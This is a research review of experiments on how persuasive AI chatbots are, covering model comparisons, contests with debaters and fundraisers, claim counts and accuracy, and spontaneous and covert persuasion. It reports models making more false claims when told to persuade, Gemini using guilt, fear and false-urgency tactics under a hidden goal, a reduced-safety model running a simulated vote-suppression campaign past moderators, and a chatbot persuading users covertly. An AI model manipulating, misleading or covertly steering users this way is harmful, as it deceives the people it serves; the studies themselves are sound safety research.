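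The later participants were also somewhat more liberal, and adjusting for such differences changed the estimated effect of the minimum wage advertisement by nearly 4 points. Rerunning Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the new prompts, alongside the new models, would have removed these problems.

Grok 4 can serve as a partial substitute because it was included in both of the 2026 paper's experiments. If newer models persuade better, the other developers' models should have led Grok 4 by more in November than in August. The table shows how far each developer's model led Grok 4, in points.

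| Position argued | Developer | Lead in August | Lead in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| For lower tuition fees | Anthropic | 3.6 | 12.3 |
| For lower tuition fees | Google | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| For lower tuition fees | OpenAI | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | Anthropic | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | Google | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | OpenAI | −1.0 | 3.8 |

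All six leads grew, by 4.2 points on average, which is roughly twice the standard error. Part of that growth may come from the study design, because the November chatbots talked only to people who disagreed with them. More of their listeners could therefore change sides, which would widen the gaps between models. Google's August model was also from its cheaper Flash line, and xAI may have changed Grok 4 in the meantime.

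With those reservations, the newer models were probably more persuasive than the ones they replaced. The reason is harder to establish because post-training changed along with general capability, as it did in Anthropic's comparison of Claude models.

### A prompt that reversed the ranking

Half of the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade. The other half received an instruction to use information, copied word for word from the British experiments, where it had worked best of the eight strategies. The information instruction had opposite effects on different models.

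| Model | Plain prompt (points) | Information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four November models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August, of more than twice its standard error. The gains for Claude and Grok on this measure are small enough to be chance. On the five-point scale, though, the information prompt clearly increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect when arguing against a higher minimum wage, from 0.56 to 0.82.

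To look for a reason, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 stood out for urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative or signing a petition. Opinions changed more in conversations with more calls to action, while citing sources and numbers made no measurable difference. This could explain why the information prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive, if it replaced calls to action with statistics. But the opinion change may have led to the calls to action, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who is already changing their mind.

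The reversal makes it risky to rank models by skill using one prompt, or an average of two. If each November model is judged by its better prompt, GPT-5 and Claude are level at just over 20 points, followed by Gemini at 15.9 and Grok at 13.7. A developer that tested GPT-5 only with the information prompt would have measured about half the effect it had with the plain prompt.

### Differences between models in earlier studies

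*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants to look for differences between models. Each study compared a model with human persuaders. On average, the models were almost exactly as persuasive as the people, with a standardised difference of 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

The researchers then sorted the 12 results from these studies into three model families and found no significant difference between them. Relative to people, GPT-4 models did slightly better than GPT-3 models, by 0.06, and better than Claude 3 models, by 0.10, but both gaps could easily be due to chance. When they adjusted for topic and for whether the model held a conversation, GPT-3 models did significantly better than GPT-4 models, and Claude 3 models significantly worse.

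Taken literally, the adjusted result would mean that an older and much weaker family was the most persuasive. It deserves little weight because the analysis estimates six quantities from 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise. The adjustment also can't cleanly separate the effect of the model from the effects of format and topic. All the GPT-3 results come from single messages and all the Claude results from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its messages were about health while its conversations were about politics.

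The human comparisons also varied, from ordinary writers to professional advertisements, and a model looks less persuasive when compared with more persuasive humans. The literature search ended in May 2025, so the meta-analysis covers none of the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested later that year. It provides no evidence for or against a link between capability and persuasion among current models.

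### Why computation is now a poor measure of capability

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models pretrained with more computation were more persuasive. This finding doesn't help much in predicting how persuasive newer models are, because pretraining computation no longer tracks capability closely.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures for a related measure, pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, so it doesn't include what the model later gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the statement, lists several models with their scores on a general capability index.

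| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are nearly identical after pretraining but 22 points apart on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

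Better methods have had a similar effect on computation. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest models may still have used more. Anthropic had already told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10²⁶ operations, according to a note by Mollick quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed to beat advertisements in early 2025, therefore falls below the same threshold as most of its far more capable successors in 2026.

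Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used 29,000 times the computation of their smallest model. On the same scale, 10²⁶ operations is about 14,000 times. Their fitted line, which rises 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, would predict that most of the 2026 Claude models are at least half a point less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. That prediction is probably wrong if persuasion follows capability.

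Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Two years of this progress is equivalent to a 36-fold increase in computation, which on the same fitted line would add about 2.5 points of persuasion without a larger training budget. This assumes that computation increased persuasion in the British experiments only by making models more capable.

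The rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter objects that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drive this result, and that people widely believe both needed enormous computation to make up for inefficient training. Those two models also had the most computation in their respective groups in the British experiments. If the commenter is right about them, persuasion may rise more steeply with capability than it appeared to rise with computation.

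However, capability gained through reinforcement learning may not make a model more persuasive. On the capability index, o1 scores more than 15 points above GPT-4o, but the two did about equally well on OpenAI's Reddit test. That test may have been too coarse to show a modest improvement. A better experiment would measure how far models across the capability index move people's opinions, using several prompts for each model.

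### What developers' own tests measure

Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that two of its 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, responded appropriately in 94% and 90% of simulated attempts to enlist them in influence operations. These figures measure whether a model will help, and give little evidence of how persuasive its help would be. Willingness also varies between developers' models. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people on harmful topics, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never did on extreme ones.

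A test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to measuring skill. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test's method, Anthropic had a version of the model with reduced safety training run whole campaigns on a simulated social media platform, including one to suppress voting. The model had to write posts and also get past moderators and opposing accounts. A model could therefore score better by managing accounts and evading moderation more effectively, even if its posts were no more persuasive.

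## AI against expert human persuaders, and where the advantage comes from

In most earlier experiments, the human persuaders were ordinary people writing for a small bonus, so a model could match them without being exceptionally good. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models against champion debaters and professional fundraisers, then investigated why the models won.

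The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave them instructions but no training in persuasion. The models are commercial assistants trained on human feedback, so they are "without targeted training" only on the weak reading of that phrase.

### Debaters, canvassers and laypeople

The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and produced 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The first three followed the design of the 2025 British conversation experiments, except that some participants talked to a human persuader instead of an AI. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A typical persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

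The human persuaders came from four groups:

- laypeople chosen at random
- laypeople who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament
- debaters who had competed at world championship level
- canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers

The experts had time to research the issues and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The models still shifted opinions by 6.0 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5), and they were also more persuasive than the laypeople. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 points, so the models' effect was nearly twice as large.

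The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. After coaching, the AI's lead was 4.1 points, roughly two points smaller than before. The comparison is inexact because the two leads come from separate experiments.

No individual human persuader did better than the AI. People within each group differed little in persuasiveness. The standard deviation was about 0.7 points, so even a debater two standard deviations above average would have beaten that average by only about 1.4 points.

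The format suited the models because everyone had to type, nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders couldn't start writing while they waited for a reply. The debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54 words. At a speaking rate of roughly 150 words a minute, they could have said nearly 240 in that time. The experiments therefore don't show that a model would beat the same debaters in a spoken argument. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might have been harder to beat.

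### Real donations

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

People gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is well established (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues' statement that the AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The stakes were also low, because people were giving away a small bonus they had just earned.

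Getting people to act may take different skills from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures; the correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero.

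Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign the petition. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

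The donation result is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose model can get people to act. It doesn't explain why models are better at changing opinions, because the researchers tested a slower version of Claude on opinions but not on donations.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Donations showed no lasting effect from either Claude or the canvassers after about four and a half months.

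A small effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. It also suggests that one conversation with a persuasive model has little long-term effect on most people's politics. Nobody has shown whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

Other studies followed people for shorter periods. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on a 2025 experiment about election candidates, reports that about one-third of the effect remained after a month. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) cite their earlier finding that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

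| Subject of the conversation | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| British policies (2025 experiment) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Election candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | nearly all |
| British policies (2026 contest) | 5 to 10 months | about 14% |

The conspiracy result is the exception. This may be because a conspiracy theory makes a factual claim, which a person can stop believing, while people keep hearing arguments from both sides of a political issue. But the studies differ in too many ways to test this explanation.

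### Slowing the model to human speed

The models averaged 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. To test whether length and speed explained their lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a restricted version of the AI that wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and took about as long to reply.

Controlling the length took some work because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by setting a new target each day:

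new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations completed. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the model's overall average back to 51.

The table also shows claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader made per conversation.

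| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4 to 5 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The restriction eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions of the AI, so the restriction must have caused the 4.2-point drop, apart from any part due to chance.

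The experiment can't show which part of the restriction mattered, since length, speed and the number of claims all changed together. Speed probably helped mostly by allowing longer messages. The two sides took strict turns, up to ten, so the AI couldn't send several messages in a row, but it could send nearly 300 words at once without keeping anyone waiting.

Participants who talked to the restricted AI rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation were also lower, but by only half as much. The restriction seems to have mainly limited what the AI could tell people, though it also made the AI less pleasant to talk to.

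### Counting the claims

If the advantage comes from information, persuaders who make more claims should change opinions more. This held across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, where the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). The relationship was about as strong among the human conditions alone (R² = 0.89) and the AI conditions alone (R² = 0.90).

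These figures describe averages for whole conditions, so they don't mean that the number of claims would predict how far a particular person moved. A close fit is also easier to get with only 13 points. No one randomly assigned the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Persuaders who make many claims also tend to write more, although the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words when the researchers analysed both together.

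It isn't clear why more claims would help. Each one might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument the listener cares about. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

#### The evidence from 2025

In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models to eight persuasion strategies, so their results are stronger evidence than a correlation. Telling models to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the baseline of 8.34 points from simply telling them to be persuasive. The next-best strategy gained only 1.37 points over that baseline. Two strategies did worse than the baseline: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and asks questions before arguing.

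The 2026 contest offers a check on the 2025 slope of 0.30 points of persuasion per extra claim. The restriction removed about 25 claims per conversation, so the loss should have been

25 × 0.30 = 7.5 points

The actual loss was 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim, even though the AI also wrote less and more slowly. The most likely explanation is that later claims in a conversation add less than earlier ones. The average conversation in 2025 contained fewer than six claims, so the slope mostly describes the effect of early claims. The two studies also used different models, which could explain part of the gap.

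#### Where the count doesn't fit

A logarithmic curve allows for diminishing returns from additional claims, but it doesn't fit every condition well. A curve drawn through the uncoached debaters (about 3 claims) and the unrestricted AI (about 37) would put the restricted AI 2.7 points behind the unrestricted AI, but the actual gap was 4.2 points. The same curve would put the coached debaters (4 to 5 claims) 5.0 points behind the unrestricted AI, but they were only 4.1 points behind.

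Chance might explain these small discrepancies. Still, the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, in messages of about the same length, and persuaded people no better. Either the debaters chose their claims better or they had some other strength that made up for making fewer.

The researchers also compared the persuasiveness of humans and AI after adjusting for the number of claims. The AI was 0.9 points more persuasive when the restricted AI was excluded, and the humans were 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the number of claims could account for most of the AI's lead. But the second is close to significant (interval −0.1 to 3.0), which suggests the debaters did something well that the number of claims doesn't capture.

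#### Removing the facts, or just shortening the messages

Costello and colleagues tested the effect of using facts separately from the effect of how many were used. In their main experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked to GPT-4, which argued against it. The researchers varied GPT-4's instructions.

| Instructions to the model | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
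|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| As short as possible | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| No facts or reasoning | – | – | 3.8 |

(The final version still told people that the theory was false.)

Taking away facts and reasoning cut the persuasive effect by about two-thirds. In the 2025 experiment on election candidates, barring the chatbots from using facts and evidence cut their effect by more than half, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. These restrictions remove several things, such as sources, details and logical argument, so "facts" here means all of these together.

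Halving the length, by contrast, did not detectably reduce persuasion. The 2025 slope predicts that losing 8.5 claims would reduce it by about 2.6 points. After adjusting for initial belief, the plausible range ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, so the slope doesn't hold here. The logarithmic curve from the 2026 contest predicts a loss of about one point, which is within that range. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on having the right counterevidence rather than a lot of it. That would also explain how coached debaters could keep up with a restricted AI that made far more claims.

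### More claims, less accuracy

A persuader pushed to give more facts may give less accurate ones. In the 2025 experiments, automated fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but that share fell when the researchers told the most persuasive models to use facts and evidence.

| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
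| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Accurate and inaccurate claims both increased in number, which the percentages alone don't show. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. So the number of accurate claims roughly doubled, from fewer than 8 to more than 15, while the number of inaccurate ones at least quadrupled, from about 2 to more than 9.

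Scale doesn't seem to be the cause of the inaccuracy. Among the models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI's post-training apparently made the model both more persuasive and less accurate.

The false claims don't appear to be what gave the models their edge. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, and inaccurate claims had no added effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. False claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims.

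False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the 2026 contest, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (R² of 0.75 against 0.89). Listeners were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Audiences therefore do little to correct a model that persuades by making many claims.

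### Persuading without working out what the listener thinks

A good human persuader is supposed to find out what the other person knows and wants, and choose arguments to suit. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires "theory of mind". In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 persuades this way.

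In one game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Nine facts describe how the proposals affect things the listener may care about, such as safety or the speed of development. The persuader knows all nine, and the listener knows five. Two of the missing facts would win the listener over, but revealing all four missing facts would make the listener choose a different proposal, so the persuader has to be selective.

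In half the games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued. In the other half, it had to ask. A persuader that reveals facts at random succeeds at most 7.5% of the time. It reaches that rate with six random draws, which give it a 22% chance of avoiding the two damaging facts and, if it avoids them, a 34% chance of having revealed both useful ones.

The first listener was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts and gave no information unless asked. The second was a person playing an assigned role, and the third was a person with their own preferences.

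| Listener | Listener's views | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | visible | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person with real preferences | hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with real preferences | visible | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it was given the listener's views, but no better than chance when it had to find them out itself. With real people, it succeeded about as often as the human persuaders, even when the listeners' views were hidden.

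o3 did this while asking role-playing listeners, whose views were hidden, an average of only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. It disclosed an average of 4.4 facts. Human persuaders asked 1.6 questions and disclosed 1.9 facts. When Moore and colleagues fed the information from o3's games to the program, the program agreed only 2% of the time, so o3 had not just happened to disclose the right facts.

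The role-players were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they were more cooperative. They volunteered what they wanted to know, and when two proposals looked equally good to them, they often accepted the persuader's choice, which the program never did. Their choices were no worse than the program's would have been on the same information, so o3 wasn't simply fooling them.

o3 may also have failed against the program because it is bad at planning a series of questions, even if it can reason about beliefs, or because the program's canned replies confused it. The results with people are also imprecise. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the role-playing games and nearly two-thirds of those with real preferences, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match their assigned or stated values. That left 23 games for o3 in the hardest condition with real preferences,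 and 18 in the condition where it succeeded 94% of the time.

The evidence shows that a model can persuade people without first working out what they think, but knowing their views may still help. With people who had real preferences, o3 succeeded more than twice as often when it could see their views, although that difference was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their exclusions.

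In the 2025 political experiments, information about the listener helped much less. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, party and other details. This added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. Success in those conversations didn't depend on choosing the right two facts, and most listeners probably found the same arguments convincing.

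A model can also respond to what someone has said without a full conversation. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, one message from GPT-5.2 that answered a person's stated reasons for believing a conspiracy theory had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. To write that message, the model had to read carefully what the person wrote, but it didn't have to plan how to draw out what they left unsaid.

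### The general abilities involved

Recall of facts is the best-supported explanation for the advantage. Models are considerably less persuasive without facts, and they can produce relevant ones on whatever subject someone brings up. Newer models may also offer more facts without being asked to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, using the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same policy positions. The newer model is the most obvious explanation for the increase, but the researchers didn't run the old and new models side by side.

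The tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters suggests that recalling facts helps only when there is room to present them. Writing fluently and quickly lets an AI present many facts. A debater may know 30 relevant facts about housing policy but would need many minutes to type them into a readable argument.

Following instructions matters too. The same GPT-4o made more than twice as many claims when told to use facts as under other instructions. But GPT-5 became less persuasive with this prompt, so the benefit depends on the model. The loose word counts in the 2026 contest also show that models don't follow every instruction closely.

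There is weaker evidence that AI has an advantage because it sounds more certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. People went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9%. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones (3.5). The researchers suggested that Claude was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. In the 2026 contest, however, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for this didn't reduce its lead.

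Storytelling and rapport don't explain the advantage any better. In the conspiracy experiment, belief fell further when GPT-4's first message contained more evidence and sources, but not when it contained more stories or attempts at rapport. Human persuaders in the 2026 contest said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones they built around information.

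## Whether models persuade when nobody asks them to

The models that beat the debaters and fundraisers had instructions to persuade. Most people who open a chatbot want something like a recipe or help with an email, and nobody has told the model to change their minds. How much it influences them then depends on how likely it is to try to persuade them, how skilled it is at persuading, and whether an unprompted argument in an ordinary chat has any effect.

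### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in everyday requests for advice and information. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations of complicated things. They turned each post into a one-sentence question and put it to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. A language model played the user and continued the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. Each model answered with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations (40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 conditions).

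Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. The table compares the models' replies, written without an instruction to persuade, with 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

| Technique | Models' replies | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 40 | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing (presenting the matter in a particular light) | 34.3% | about 5% |

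Only three of 7,657 replies contained no persuasive technique, but the list of techniques is so broad that it covers most of what a helpful answer contains. Logical appeals were most common, at 82%, in replies to questions from the forum for simple explanations, where people mostly want to know how something works. Because the measure flags nearly every reply, it can't distinguish a chatbot that is pushing a conclusion from one that is explaining something.

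The labels for rare techniques are also shaky. Two people labelled 53 replies by hand as a check, and their agreement beyond chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.85 overall but only 0.60 when rare techniques counted as much as common ones.

Models relied on reasons and evidence, while Reddit users more often appealed to negative emotions or personal experience. The models' techniques also varied by topic, with encouragement appearing in 53% of replies about mental health, against 20% overall. The user's style made little difference. In the British conversation experiments, telling models to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, so the way assistants ordinarily reply already resembles what worked best there. That fits the view that persuasiveness is a by-product of being useful. But Poungpeth and colleagues used simulated users, so they couldn't measure whether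 these replies would change anyone's beliefs.

### Taking a side without an instruction

A stricter test is whether a model argues for a particular claim without being asked. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) adapted a benchmark of 600 claims from the research organisation FAR.AI. The original benchmark instructs the model to persuade a simulated user who doubts the claim. Chang and colleagues removed those instructions and counted how often the model's first reply still contained an attempt to persuade the user. One-sided arguments, open advocacy and rhetorical techniques all counted as attempts.

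The benchmark does not measure whether the user changes their mind. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, FAR.AI's account of the original, explains why. Testing harmful persuasion on people is expensive and raises ethical problems, and simulated users do not reliably show what real people would believe. An attempt that fails in a test might also work on someone more vulnerable.

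The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open assistant with 7 billion parameters.

| Kind of claim | First replies that tried to persuade |
|---|---|
| Harmless and factual | 91% |
| Controversial, such as banning all abortions | 78% |
| Harmless opinion, such as fresh juice tasting better than bottled | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% |
| Plainly harmful, such as kidnapping someone | 0% |

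The 91% is mostly reassuring, because a user who doubts a true claim needs correcting. The 78% is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues describe the model's usual replies as balanced, and their example on abortion gives arguments on both sides. Any balanced reply will include arguments for the claim, and the simulated user always starts out against it, so the evaluator may have counted some balanced replies as persuasion.

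The researchers then tried to raise these rates by activation steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal calculations while it writes. They extracted patterns for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). The steered models showed these traits but didn't reliably try to persuade more often. With the hallucination pattern, for example, attempts on conspiracy theories rose from 24% to 28%. If each category contains 100 claims, a difference that small could easily be chance.

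Even a pattern built from 36 pairs of persuasive and non-persuasive replies had no consistent effect. This is some evidence that a shift in persona alone won't make a model start persuading people, though a different pattern or a stronger push might have worked.

Fine-tuning did raise the rates. After training on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, taken from Anthropic's 2024 dataset with the deceptive ones removed, the model tried to persuade users to believe conspiracy theories 59% of the time, up from 23%. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. Every training example was a claim followed by an argument for it, so the model may simply have learned to defend any claim it was given.

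### Gemini with and without instructions to manipulate

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro measured propensity and success separately. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, with one each on public policy, finance and health in Britain (3,590 people), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). Participants gave their views on a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

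About a third of the participants read cards with mostly one-sided arguments. The others chatted with one of two versions of Gemini for at least five turns. Both versions had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy. The first was also told to use manipulative tactics, while the second was told not to deceive people or invent information. The second version shows what Gemini does without being told to manipulate people, but not what it does without being told to persuade them.

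The researchers measured propensity only in the policy conversations, where a language model checked Gemini's replies for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a persuasive goal. The goal alone was therefore enough to produce some of them. Gemini would probably use them less often with no goal, but the study didn't test that.

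The researchers measured success by whether people became more certain of a view they already leaned towards or switched to the other side. They also gave people the chance to do things such as sign a petition or invest a small bonus.

| Subject | Gemini compared with the cards | What the instruction to manipulate added |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions strengthened and switched more views, and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
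| Finance | Both versions strengthened and switched more views, and got more people to invest their bonus | More views strengthened |
| Health | The manipulative version switched more views; the other version strengthened fewer | More views switched |

The cards were persuasive too, so these comparisons understate how much Gemini influenced people. The cards worked unusually well in the health experiments, which may be one reason Gemini did worst there.

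Frequent manipulation didn't consistently predict success. In the policy experiments, the instruction more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but didn't detectably change more minds. But with about 1,100 people in each condition, the researchers could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged others or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues tested many combinations of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

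Results from one country poorly predicted results in another, especially for India, where they differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. All nine experiments used Gemini 3 Pro, so they don't show how often or how effectively later Gemini models manipulate people.

### Eight weeks of persuasion in ordinary chats

In all these experiments with people, the participants had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave people a chatbot for eight weeks and let the subject come up naturally. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

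- a chatbot that quietly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation

Over the eight weeks, the stealth chatbot moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the stealth chatbot shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

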